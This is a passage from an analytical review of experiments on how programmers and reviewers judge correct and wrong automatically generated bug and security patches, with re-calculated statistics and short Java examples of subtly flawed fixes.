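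The success rate rose from 37.5% to 97.8%, which is 2.6 times as high. The most it could have risen was 2.7 times, to 100%. When almost everyone succeeds, the odds also depend heavily on one or two people. If one more participant had failed, the success rate would have been 95.6%, but the raw odds ratio would have dropped from 73 to 36.

The coefficient for wrong suggestions is −1.04, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.35, a 65% reduction. The success rate fell by a little under half, from 37.5% to 20%. If the probability had fallen by 65%, about 5 of the 40 participants would have succeeded, not 8. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeat the misreading in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, where they cite the 65% as a fall in the participants' "success rate".

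The fall in correct patches is also statistically uncertain (p = 0.08, which implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds multiplier of roughly 0.11 to 1.14). As in 2014, wrong patches probably reduced the number of correct fixes, but the data are consistent with no effect. The rise in wrong submissions is much better established (p < 0.0001).

### How often suggestions need to be correct

Eladawy and colleagues found that the odds of a correct patch were 2.6 times as high with a machine-made suggestion as without one, counting correct and wrong suggestions together. That figure depends on the mix the researchers chose, which was 45 sessions with correct suggestions and 40 with wrong ones. A real tool may produce a very different mix.

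The raw rates in the table allow a rough estimate for other mixes. This calculation is not in the paper. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are correct, and suppose that people respond to each kind as they did in the experiment. The share of sessions that end in a correct patch is then

0.978*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

This exceeds the 37.5% that people achieved without suggestions once *p* is above 22.5%, or about 23%. Nobody submitted a wrong patch after a correct machine-made suggestion, so the share of sessions that end in a wrong patch is

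0.675(1 − *p*)

This stays at or below the 15% for people without suggestions only if *p* is at least 78%.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Sessions ending in a correct patch | Sessions ending in a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 37.5% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 33.8% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 13.5% |

Between the two thresholds, suggestions produce more correct patches and also more wrong ones, so their value depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. If one additional wrong patch cancels the benefit of one additional correct patch, suggestions are worthwhile when at least 48% of them are correct. If it cancels the benefit of five, at least 67% must be correct.

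The tools of that period were near the middle of this range. TBar supplied eight of the nine wrong suggestions in the experiment. Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2019), who built TBar, found that it produced plausible patches for 81 bugs and correct ones for 43 of them, or 53%. When they gave it the exact location of each bug, it produced plausible patches for 102 bugs and correct ones for 74, or 73%. Eladawy and colleagues also mention SapFix, a repair tool that Facebook used internally, whose developers judged 48% of its patches correct. At any of these rates, people would fix more bugs but also submit more wrong patches.

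About 80% of the agent patches that Yu and colleagues tested survived the strengthened tests, which is just above the upper threshold but too close to it to be conclusive. The threshold is based on 6 wrong patches in one condition and 27 in another, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere between about 52% and 90%. The lower threshold could be anywhere between about 0% and 45%. Including the developer-written suggestions would raise the upper threshold to 83%, because four people who were given one still submitted a wrong patch. Wu and colleagues decline to pool error rates from different studies, since each rate depends on which patches the researchers collected and how they checked them.

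The calculation also assumes that people treat wrong suggestions the same way however rare they are. Someone who has just seen 20 correct suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully. If so, a more accurate tool would still lead to fewer wrong submissions, but the reduction would be smaller than the formula predicts, and the threshold would be higher.

### Time

Participants took 24.9 minutes on average without a suggestion, 23.5 with a wrong one, 19.6 with a correct machine-made one and 16.6 with the developers' fix. They were statistically significantly faster with either kind of correct suggestion than with none (p = 0.0097 for machine-made, p < 0.001 for developer-written). They were also significantly faster with the developers' fix than with a wrong suggestion (p = 0.0011), but the difference between correct machine-made patches and wrong suggestions was not significant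 (p = 0.10). The paper concludes that people work faster with correct suggestions than with wrong ones, but its results firmly support this only for developer-written patches.

Debugging with a wrong suggestion took about as long as debugging with none (p = 0.98). Eladawy and colleagues write that their results support the 2014 finding that low-quality suggestions slow debugging, but neither experiment showed a slowdown relative to a control group.

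The time limit probably hides some of the benefit of having a suggestion. Of the 40 people without one, 15 submitted nothing, and the average includes the time at which they stopped, not the time they would have needed to fix the bug. As in the earlier experiments, people with a wrong suggestion are unlikely to have simply copied it, since they spent on average more than three quarters of the half hour they were given.

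### Doubts that did not stop the submission

After each bug, participants rated the suggestion's quality from 0 to 10. Wrong suggestions averaged 6.05, significantly lower than the 8.75 for correct machine-made ones and the 8.17 for developer-written ones (p < 0.0001). In written comments, one participant described a wrong patch as "treating symptoms rather than disease", and another, who had used one to pass all the tests, was unsure whether it had fixed the bug.

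Eladawy and colleagues' conclusion that developers showed a strong ability to identify wrong suggestions is stronger than the ratings support. An average of 6.05 is above the middle of the scale, and a few very low scores could produce the gap even if most people noticed nothing. Each participant also saw one wrong suggestion and two correct ones, and could rank the wrong one lowest without believing it was wrong. The comments are better evidence that some people had real doubts, but they don't show how many.

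The researchers separately asked participants to explain the cause of the bug. Explanations had to go beyond the symptom, so "a null pointer exception" did not count as understanding. By this standard, participants did not show that they understood the bug in 30 of 40 sessions with a wrong suggestion (75%) and 27 of 89 with a correct one (30%). Some may have understood more than they wrote. There is also no figure for people without suggestions, so the difference could arise because wrong suggestions hid the cause or because correct ones revealed it. It is very plausible that correct suggestions revealed the cause, because a correct patch for a missing null check more or less shows what was missing.

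People who did not understand the bug submitted the suggestion in 23 of 30 sessions when it was wrong (77%) and in 20 of 27 when it was correct (74%). These rates are nearly the same, so their approval did not filter out the wrong patches. If those 23 submissions kept the fault in the suggestion, they account for most of the 27 wrong patches, and at most four came from the ten people who showed that they understood the bug. This contrast may partly reflect differences in difficulty, since a bug that is easy to understand is also easier to fix.

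Participants may have submitted patches they doubted partly because they had limited time to fix each bug, faced no penalty for a wrong patch, and often had nothing else to submit. A developer with the same doubts at work could submit the patch with a note that it needs a closer look. The participants wrote such notes in the survey, but the researchers still had to count the patch. Some of the 27 wrong submissions may therefore have been best guesses rather than approvals.

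Another reason is that people can suspect a patch is wrong without knowing what to change. To replace it, they need to know which input it handles wrongly and what should happen instead. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition, in this case whether a function's result is right. The participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. Yet they rated the incorrect assertions as slightly less complete on average (2.35 compared with 2.66), so they had some sense of which were weaker.

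The worst case in that experiment involved a function that returns the distinct elements shared by two lists. The incorrect assertion compares the result with the elements of the first list that also appear in the second, without removing duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right answer is `[1]`, but the assertion passes only if the function returns `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of participants recognised this assertion as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. The error is obvious to a reader who thinks of a list with a repeated element, but nothing in the assertion prompts that thought.

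Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. The participants in the 2024 experiment who wrote about their doubts may have suspected a problem without finding an example that confirmed it. Finding one takes effort. In the experiment with 86 programmers, those who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

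People may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In group interviews with software engineering students, *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) found several who used AI despite knowing it might give them incorrect information, and who at first could do little or no checking without consequences. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about their use of AI-generated code. About 73% said they checked it by running it and looking at the output, while only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Running the code does little to expose a bug in a patch that already passes every test. All but one respondent had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though this doesn't show how often it happens.

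If the missing step is finding a concrete failure, tools that make differences in behaviour visible should help. Wang and colleagues tested one, called iFix, which runs the original program and several candidate patches and displays the values of the relevant variables next to each other. One of their bugs is in a statistical test that multiplies the sizes of two samples:

```java
// original: later arithmetic with this int overflows
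final int n1n2prod = n1 * n2;

// correct patch
final double n1n2prod = n1 * n2;

// wrong patch that also passes the tests
int n1n2prod = n1 * 2 * 2;
```

With 1,500 values in each sample, a later step multiplies the product by 3,001. The result is too large for Java's `int` type, so it becomes negative, and the program then tries to take its square root. The wrong patch avoids the overflow by ignoring the size of the second sample. In iFix's table, a user can see the negative number in the original program, work out that the type is too small, and choose the patch that changes only the type.

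Each of the 28 participants worked on one bug with iFix, one with InPaFer's questions and one with only the list of patches. All 28 chose the correct patch with iFix, 26 did with InPaFer and 20 did with neither tool. iFix also reduced the average time to 7.5 minutes, from 11.8 with neither tool. But this task was easier than the one in 2024, because the list always contained a correct patch and participants never had to conclude that every patch was wrong. A person with a single suggestion can't compare it with a better one, although seeing its values next to those of the original program might still help.

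### How far the results apply to current tools

The participants were students working on unfamiliar code, without colleagues to ask. The original developers would know what a method is for and might recognise a wrong patch much sooner. They would also have to deal with the consequences of merging it. Both differences suggest that the 67.5% rate is too high for maintainers. But the researchers had chosen bugs with small fixes in one place and had explicitly warned participants about the tests, and neither is typical of everyday review.

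Because participants did not know that a program had written some of the suggestions, the results can't separate automation bias from a general readiness to accept any code that passes the tests. Labeling those suggestions as machine-generated might make people more suspicious or more trusting. The 40 participants rated their likelihood of using such a tool at 9.0 out of 10, and only one said the suggestions were confusing, although each of them had received a wrong one.

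The three repair tools also predate today's language models. They changed a few lines and offered no explanation, while a coding agent can describe the cause of a bug, justify its patch and add tests. This could help a reviewer understand the bug, which most participants with wrong suggestions failed to do. It could also make a wrong patch more convincing. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall, even when the comments were accurate. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99 on a scale of 0 to 5), but not more accurate. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and were about single short functions, so the result may not apply to newer models' explanations of whole patches.

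One debugging experiment with a language model used mathematical proof instead of tests to decide whether a fix was correct. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers without the model did as well or better on most measures. The exceptions were complete novices with simple bugs and experts in the programming language, who could use the model to reach a solution faster. Some of the model's suggestions looked reasonable but misled people. However, the sample was small, and the model was GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would give fewer wrong suggestions, but we can't tell from this experiment whether people would be any better at recognising those that remained.

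## How reviewers judge correct and wrong security patches

Reviewers usually have to judge a patch as it stands, whereas people in the debugging experiments could edit a suggested patch or write their own. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) studied this task in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, using patches for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can exploit. Such a patch has to remove the vulnerability without breaking anything for ordinary users.

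Eighty master's students in computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took part, and 72 gave valid answers, although the published tables count 73 answers for every patch. Most had used Java, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so they first had 90 minutes of training. In a three-hour lab session, they reviewed seven vulnerabilities from real Java projects. Each vulnerability came with four or five patches that had passed the tests, each from a different repair tool. The students marked every patch as correct, partly correct or wrong, and had to choose one patch per vulnerability to adopt.

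The researchers compared these answers with expert labels. The labels follow the scheme in *APR4Vul* (Bui, Paramitha and colleagues, 2023), in which three experts discussed each patch until they agreed. A correct patch closes the hole and keeps the program working. A partly correct patch closes the hole but may break something else, so it still counts as wrong in the sense used so far. This section uses "fully wrong" for patches the experts labeled "wrong", to distinguish them from partly correct ones. The students saw 7 correct, 10 partly correct and 17 fully wrong patches.

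### Judgments of each patch

| Expert label | Judgments | Students said "correct" | Students said "partly correct" | Students said "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 511 | 113 (22%) | 114 (22%) | 284 (56%) |
| Partly correct | 730 | 49 (7%) | 134 (18%) | 547 (75%) |
| Fully wrong | 1,241 | 127 (10%) | 286 (23%) | 828 (67%) |

These totals are sums of the published counts for each patch. The paper's text reports that students classified 43% of wrong patches as wrong, which does not match these counts.

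If only the answer "correct" counts as approval, the students approved 176 of 1,971 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of about 9%, and rejected 78% of the correct ones. If "partly correct" also counts, the false acceptance rate is 30% and the false rejection rate is 56%. Under the stricter definition, the odds that an accepted patch is wrong would be 0.40 times the odds for a submitted patch. If 20% of submitted patches were wrong, about 9% of the accepted ones would be, but the project would also have rejected most of the correct patches.

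Papotti and colleagues predicted in their registered plan, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), that students would recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones. The results matched the prediction, and they conclude that code review is an effective but resource-intensive filter. However, the students answered "wrong" in 67% of all their judgments, and a student who called every patch wrong would also have matched the prediction. A better test is how often they answered "wrong" for each type of patch, which was about 67% for fully wrong patches and 56% for correct ones, a difference of only 11 percentage points.

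The plan also predicted that students would call partly correct patches "correct" as often as correct ones. Instead, they did so 7% of the time for partly correct patches and 22% for correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

### What the students adopted

The students had to adopt one patch for each vulnerability, even if they disliked all the options. For three of the seven vulnerabilities, no tool had produced a correct patch.

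| Program and flaw | Correct / partly correct / fully wrong patches on offer | Adopted correct | Adopted partly correct | Adopted fully wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaMelody, script injection | 1 / 3 / 0 | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| XStream, unsafe loading of data | 1 / 2 / 2 | 31 | 17 | 25 |
| Cloud Foundry UAA, information leak | 2 / 1 / 2 | 30 | 8 | 35 |
| Commons Compress, infinite loop | 3 / 0 / 2 | 43 | 0 | 30 |
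| Commons Imaging, infinite loop | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 | 28 | 45 |
| Spring Framework, access to files outside a folder | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Jenkins, infinite loop | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Total | 7 / 10 / 17 | 149 | 81 | 281 |

The printed table gives 28 adoptions of the partly correct patch for Cloud Foundry UAA, but the counts for the individual tools show that the number should be 8.

Students adopted a correct patch 29% of the times they saw one, a partly correct patch 11% of the time, and a fully wrong patch 23% of the time. When at least one correct patch was available, students adopted a correct one in 149 of 292 cases (51%), compared with the 36% expected from random picks. All of this advantage came from JavaMelody and XStream. Students did no better than chance on Cloud Foundry UAA and Commons Compress.

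Distrust of patches that disable or remove code seems to have counted against correct ones, as with the PHP bug in Cambronero and colleagues' experiment. In the comments on Commons Compress, some students objected to patches that "just remove parts of the code", while others saw that the removed code was useless and that removing it fixed the bug.

The students adopted fully wrong patches 281 times but judged such patches correct only 127 times, so in at least 154 of these adoptions (55%) the student had not judged the patch correct. Counting only adoptions would therefore greatly overestimate how often the students believed a wrong patch was correct.

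Students adopted patches most often from SeqTrans, the only tool designed for security. It had a patch for every vulnerability, and students adopted it in 185 of 511 cases (36%), compared with about 21% expected by chance. At that stage they did not know what kind of tool it was. Only its JavaMelody patch was correct, and the other six account for 140 of the 281 adoptions of fully wrong patches. For Commons Imaging, 45 of 73 students adopted SeqTrans's fully wrong patch over four partly correct ones.

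Papotti and colleagues speculate that SeqTrans's patches looked like security fixes because they contained familiar patterns. This could explain the result, but the researchers did not test it by varying how the patches looked. When they later told students that a patch came from a security tool, which was not always true, more students adopted it, whether or not it was correct.

The researchers' figures give little support for their further suspicion that students favoured patches near the top of the list. Students adopted patches in the first three positions 362 times, and the researchers' model, based on how convincing each type of patch was, predicts 357. Students chose the second patch more often than predicted and the first less often.

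### What makes one adequate patch more attractive than another

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 2026) studied in more detail what attracts reviewers to a patch. They recruited 111 master's students from three universities and 14 professionals from three companies. After excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, they analysed the answers of 79 students and all 14 professionals.

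Each participant reviewed four real Java vulnerabilities. For each one, they saw the code of the affected methods and two patches side by side, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. They knew that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, but not that language models had written them. They rated each patch on six statements, chose the better patch and explained their choice.

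The researchers found no faults in the eight patches. They ran tests that fail on the vulnerable code, then checked by hand that each patch could fix the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behaviour. All 372 choices were therefore between two adequate patches, so the experiment does not measure how often reviewers accept incorrect ones. A hand check can miss a subtle fault.

Because correctness hardly varied, the experiment helps identify what else affects reviewers' choices. The researchers used logistic regression to relate each choice to the differences between the two patches' ratings. Four of the six ratings had a statistically significant effect. The table shows how much a one-point advantage on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a patch when the other ratings stayed the same.

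| Statement about the patch | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|
| It preserves the existing functionality | 2.6 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.5 |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.1 |
| It can be applied directly, with no further changes | 1.9 |

The second and third statements had separate effects. When participants thought two patches were equally likely to remove the vulnerability, they still tended to choose the one whose method they understood better. The researchers concluded from ratings of the fourth statement that people prefer patches that are easy to install. But someone who thinks a patch needs further changes may think it is incomplete, so these ratings probably also reflect beliefs about correctness.

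The regression can't establish that these impressions caused the choices, because a participant who already preferred one patch may have rated it higher on everything. The model also treats the 372 choices as independent, although each person made four of them.

Participants mentioned security in 45% of their written explanations, ease of understanding in 36%, and robustness or unchanged behaviour in 31%. In the few explanations that described a conflict between security and readability, participants usually favoured security. One participant found the second patch easier to understand but chose the first because only the first checked the file name.

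About 82% of participants said that comments in the patches had influenced their choices. Yet the majority chose Claude's patch for all four vulnerabilities, even though it had fewer comments than GPT-4o's for three of them. What the comments explained may have mattered more than how many there were, or participants may have overestimated the comments' influence.

Students and professionals gave different reasons. Students mentioned security in 49% of their answers and professionals in 27%, while professionals mentioned good coding practices more often (14% compared with 3%). Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two groups' choices were more alike, with students picking Claude's patch 63% of the time and professionals 70%. No predictor was significant in the regression for professionals alone, which is unsurprising with only 56 choices from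 14 people.

Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because the patches had passed the tests, a habit that would be dangerous with a wrong patch. The professionals may instead have correctly worked out that both patches fixed the vulnerability, leaving only matters such as style and maintainability to compare. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not include a patch that left the vulnerability open.

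The participants also learned who had supposedly written the patches only from the researchers, who told them after the first choice and falsely attributed one patch to a person. Participants switched away from their chosen patch in 17% of cases if the researchers had attributed it to a language model and in 6% if they had attributed it to a person.

### How the same impressions can mislead

Choosing the patch that is easiest to understand is reasonable when all the patches are adequate, but it can lead a reviewer to choose an incorrect patch when one is wrong.

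A clear account of how a patch removes the flaw may describe only what the patch is meant to do. One of the four vulnerabilities was in Commons Compress, which unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place a file outside the target folder if a neighbouring folder's name began with the target folder's name. This invented check has the same fault:

```java
// Reject entries that would land outside the target folder
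if (!path.startsWith("/srv/out")) {
    throw new IOException("Entry is outside the target folder");
}
```

The comment is clear, the error message is helpful, and the check stops writes to `/etc/passwd`. But it allows `/srv/out-private/keys`, because that path also starts with `/srv/out`. Adding a slash to the end of the folder name would fix this. A reviewer who reads the comment and confirms that the code compares the path with the folder may feel that they understand the fix. To find the error, they have to think of another folder whose name begins with `out`, just as the people judging assertions had to think of a list with a repeated element.

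Preserved functionality is an even weaker sign that a patch has fixed the vulnerability, because a patch that does nothing also preserves functionality. A correct patch has to change how the program treats malicious input, and it may have to delete code, as in the Commons Compress example from the 2024 experiment. Three vulnerabilities in that experiment came with both partly correct and fully wrong patches. For all three, students adopted the fully wrong patches more often, on average, than the partly correct ones, even though the partly correct patches fixed the vulnerability. Students may have noticed lost functionality more easily than a remaining vulnerability. However, SeqTrans generated one of the fully wrong patches for each of these vulnerabilities, and the appearance of its patches could also explain the preference.

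Whether a patch seems ready to apply depends on how much of the program the reviewer can see. Another of the vulnerabilities, in the data-cleaning program OpenRefine, let an attacker make the program read private files while it processed an XML document. Suppose a program creates XML readers in two places and a patch secures only one. The patch would look finished to someone who saw only the method it changed, while a complete fix might look more troublesome because it changed more files. Iannone and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing vulnerabilities confined to a single file. Their participants could not browse the rest of the program, which someone would have to check in an ordinary review.

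A patch with more code can also look safer. Participants praised better error handling in 16% of their answers, and some liked patches that checked the input more than once. A second check with the same gap as the first adds no protection, but it may make the patch look more thorough.

### Choosing between two patches and approving one

A reviewer who must choose between two patches can pick the one that seems better. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a single patch also needs a standard for what is good enough. A forced choice gives no information about that standard, because even the strictest reviewer has to pick a wrong patch when both are wrong.

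The ratings in the 2026 experiment come closer to judgments of single patches. Participants rated whether each patch removed the vulnerability, giving GPT-4o's patches an average of 3.8 and Claude's 3.9, where 4 meant "probably yes". These averages suggest that people leaned towards believing both patches worked, but they don't show how many would have approved either one alone.

Pairing a correct patch with a wrong one would at least measure how well people tell them apart. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, relates this ability to the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r*. If reviewers' impressions of correct and wrong patches follow normal distributions with the same spread, the expected share of pairs in which they pick the correct patch is

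Φ((*z*(1 − *r*) − *z*(*a*)) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is its inverse. The formula can compare groups that applied very different standards, including the 20 students who judged patches in Zhang and colleagues' debugging study and the participants in the pilot for the 2024 security experiment. The pilot produced 16 usable sets of answers and did not include SeqTrans, so the last row of the table omits SeqTrans's patches to cover the same 27 patches as the pilot. Only the answer "correct" counts as approval in the two security groups.

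| Group | Wrong patches approved | Correct patches approved | Expected correct choices between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging study, 2022 | 76% | 91% | 68% |
| Security pilot | 24% | 44% | 65% |
| Main security experiment, same patches | 8% | 19% | 65% |

On this estimate, all three groups were about equally good at telling correct patches from wrong ones, and only moderately better than chance, but the share of wrong patches they approved ranged from 8% to 76%. These differences in approval are far too large to be due to chance, though the close agreement in the last column may be partly luck because the first two groups were small.

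The students in the main security experiment may have been strict because they saw several competing patches and assumed that most must be wrong. But the students in the pilot also saw several patches at once and were much more lenient, so the number of patches can't be the whole explanation. A low false acceptance rate in one experiment may reflect strictness more than an ability to find errors, and reviewers may be less strict when they see a single patch with a plausible explanation.

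Iannone and colleagues propose a follow-up in which participants can edit the patches or write their own, and some receive deliberately incorrect patches that still pass the tests. This would show whether participants carry the errors into their final code. To also measure false acceptance, the experiment would need to let participants reject a patch without having to replace it.

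## Whether experience helps people spot a wrong patch

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, and more experienced people might have noticed more of the wrong patches. Experience can mean years of programming, knowledge of how attackers exploit software, or familiarity with the codebase that the patch changes, and a person can have any one of these without the others. Researchers have mostly measured years of programming, which is the easiest to ask about.

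### Years of programming

In the 2014 experiment, 72 of the 95 participants reported how long they had programmed in Java. The average was 4.4 years and the maximum was 14. Tao and colleagues classed those above the average as experts and those below it as novices.

Experts submitted correct patches 60% of the time when given only the name of the buggy method, 76% with a high-quality patch, and 45% with a low-quality one. The novices' rate rose from 44% with the method's name to 74% with a high-quality patch, nearly matching the experts. Tao and colleagues describe the novices' trend as "similar yet sharper", which suggests that patches influence inexperienced people more.

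Their own statistics give little support for this. Overall, each additional year of Java experience multiplied the odds of a correct submission by about 1.13 (p = 0.02). The researchers tested whether experience also changed the effect of the patches by adding an interaction to their regression, which lets the effect of each aid vary with years of Java. The interaction barely improved the model (p = 0.55).

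The experiment was too small to settle whether novices and experts responded equally to patch quality, and the p-value of 0.55 does not show that they did. A high-quality patch multiplied the novices' odds of success by about 3.6 and the experts' by about 2.1, a ratio of about 1.7. Even if all 337 patches had come from people who reported their experience, spread evenly across the two groups and three aids, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.55 to 5.4.

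Experience also did not appear to protect people from bad patches. The experts' success rate fell by 15 percentage points with a low-quality patch, the same as for all participants. The experts' 45% success rate may even overstate their ability. Many of them were probably engineers and Mechanical Turk workers, who took part online and submitted patches for fewer than half of their bugs, whereas the students skipped almost none. People who skip the bugs they cannot fix will have a higher success rate on the rest.

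In a more direct test of recognition, Eladawy and colleagues (2024) checked whether more experienced participants rated wrong suggestions lower relative to correct ones, and found no significant relationship. Experience also did not predict whether participants submitted a patch, whether it was correct or how long they took, and it did not change the effect of the suggestions.

Participants submitted a wrong patch in 67.5% of the sessions with a wrong suggestion, so it is odd that Eladawy and colleagues infer from the experiment that novices may already be good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. It is at least as likely that few participants at any level of experience could do so reliably.

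The participants also differed too little in experience for a strong test. All were students, with a median of 1.75 years of Java and a maximum of 8. Their general programming experience looks more varied, from 1 to 41 years with a median of 6, but this range depends heavily on one extreme value. The oldest participant with a recorded age was 34, so the 41-year figure either belongs to one of the 13 people with no recorded age or is a mistake. If only one person reported 41 years, leaving that person out would reduce the standard deviation from 6.5 years to less than 4, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

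Also, only 8 of the 40 sessions with a wrong suggestion ended in a correct patch. If the more experienced half of the participants had produced 6 of these and the less experienced half 2, the more experienced half would have had three times the success rate, but the difference would not have been statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24). Only a split of 7 to 1 or 8 to 0 would have been. The experiment therefore rules out only a very large benefit of experience, and only among students.

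Total years of experience may also be the wrong measure. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* recorded experience with the programming language separately from experience with general programming and program proving, and found that experts in the language were among the few participants who benefited from the model. But a proof tool checked every fix, so participants did not have to notice wrong ones themselves.

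More experienced people seem to judge more harshly. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers with one year of experience rated a model's explanations of code faults higher on all five scales than those with three years did. The researchers attribute this to critical thinking that develops with experience. But lower ratings show better judgment only if they fall mainly on the bad explanations. The students in the main security experiment approved far fewer wrong patches than the pilot group did, but were no better at telling wrong patches from correct ones.

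### Professionals who could see the right answer

The largest set of judgments by professionals comes from a check on how researchers label patches. Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, recruited 35 professional developers, 33 of them from two large software companies. The developers averaged 3.5 years of work experience, and the most experienced had 10. They judged 189 patches that eight repair tools had generated for 13 real Java projects.

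Five developers judged each patch. They saw it next to the fix by the project's developers, along with the source files and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether the two patches were equivalent. Each developer had 27 patches and had agreed to spend up to an hour, which leaves about two minutes per patch.

| Level of agreement | Patches | Judged incorrect | Judged correct |
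|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same answer | 118 (62%) | 95 | 23 |
| All agreed, ignoring "don't know" | 155 (82%) | 132 | 23 |
| A majority gave the same answer | 187 (99%) | 152 | 35 |

The developers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Le and colleagues consider this high enough to treat the majority's answers as a reference standard. Still, for 34 of the 189 patches, at least one developer said yes and another said no, even though they could see the correct fix.

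Most of the individual errors appear to have been slips. The researchers asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority about a patch to look at it again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. One of the other three was unsure about a complicated expression, and another had objected to a difference that others might consider minor.

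The table can also be used to estimate roughly how often an individual developer accepted a wrong patch. Of the 152 patches that the majority called incorrect, about 20 had at least one vote for "correct". None can have had more than two, or the majority would have called the patch correct. The estimated false acceptance rate for individual judgments is therefore between about 3% and 6%, compared with 76% for the students in Zhang and colleagues' debugging study.

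That difference may have nothing to do with experience. The professionals, unlike the students, could compare each patch with a correct one. Many of the patches the professionals reviewed also came from GenProg, which often deletes code, and Kali, which only deletes code. A reviewer at work rarely has a correct fix to compare with, because the patch would be unnecessary if one existed.

The study did not report comparing developers by experience. The companies classed 20 of the developers as junior and 15 as senior, using three years of work as the dividing line. Le and colleagues spread both groups evenly, so about three juniors and two seniors judged each patch. They published all the answers, so anyone could check whether juniors accepted more of the wrong patches, although the results would apply only to people who have the correct fix to compare against.

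### Experts in program repair

Researchers who build repair tools are very familiar with wrong patches. Three groups of them had already labeled the 189 patches, which came from both their own tools and competing ones. Their labels matched the majority label for 166 (88.8%) of the 187 patches that had one, and for 89.0% of the 118 patches with a unanimous label.

| Majority of developers | Tool builders: correct | Tool builders: incorrect | Tool builders: unknown |
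|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 133 | 9 |

Most of the 89% agreement comes from patches that both sides rejected. The tool builders accepted 43 patches, and the majority considered 10 of those (23%) incorrect. Their false acceptance rate was only about 7% (10 of the 152 incorrect patches). The share of errors among the accepted patches is much higher because more than 80% of all the patches were incorrect.

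One disputed patch concerns the stopwatch class in Apache Commons Lang. If a program paused the watch and then stopped it, the `stop` method overwrote the time of the pause, so the result included time when the watch should not have been running. The two fixes add different conditions to the same line:

```java
// developers' fix: record the time only if the watch is running
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)
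    stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();

// generated patch: record it only if no stop time is stored yet
if (-1 == stopTime)
    stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

The generated patch handles the pause correctly, and the researchers who labeled it judged it correct, but the independent developers judged it incorrect. In the library's code at that time, taking a split time also stored a value in `stopTime` while the watch kept running. With the generated patch, a program that starts the watch, takes a split time and then stops it would get the split time as its final result. The developers may have worked this out or just seen that the conditions were different. To find the failure, a reviewer has to know or look up what else in the class changes `stopTime`.

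A second expert who checks the labels does not always catch such errors. Zhu, Sun and colleagues introduced Recoder, one of the three tools in the 2024 experiment, in *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair* (2021). Two of them independently compared every patch with the official fix and counted it as correct only if both agreed. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. Yet Eladawy and colleagues report that Recoder's creators later found mistakes in their labels, with several patches marked as correct that were wrong.

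Zhu and colleagues originally reported 53 correctly repaired bugs on the main benchmark. The abstract of the revised paper gives 51, with a note that the new version "corrects some errors" but no list of them. A high kappa shows that two people gave the same answers, but they can agree on a wrong answer if both overlook the same case.

In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), 27 undergraduates examined 174 patches that tool builders had marked as correct, with the official fix for comparison. Three students judged each patch, and all three agreed on 153, calling 151 correct and 2 incorrect. In an earlier study, other researchers had checked 11 more patches from the same collection and found 2 wrong. That higher share may mean the students were too lenient, or those 11 patches may have been unusually bad.

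The students were unanimous more often than the professionals (88% versus 62%), but this does not mean that students are more reliable. Unanimity required only three students to agree, compared with five professionals. Nearly all of the patches the students judged were also probably correct, whereas the professionals judged a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

### Errors that people and generated tests miss

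Le and colleagues also checked the patches with two automatic test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop. DiffTGen looks for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix give different outputs. Randoop generates random sequences of method calls. The researchers ran Randoop on the fixed program 30 times per bug, for up to five minutes each time, then checked whether the generated patch gave the same results.

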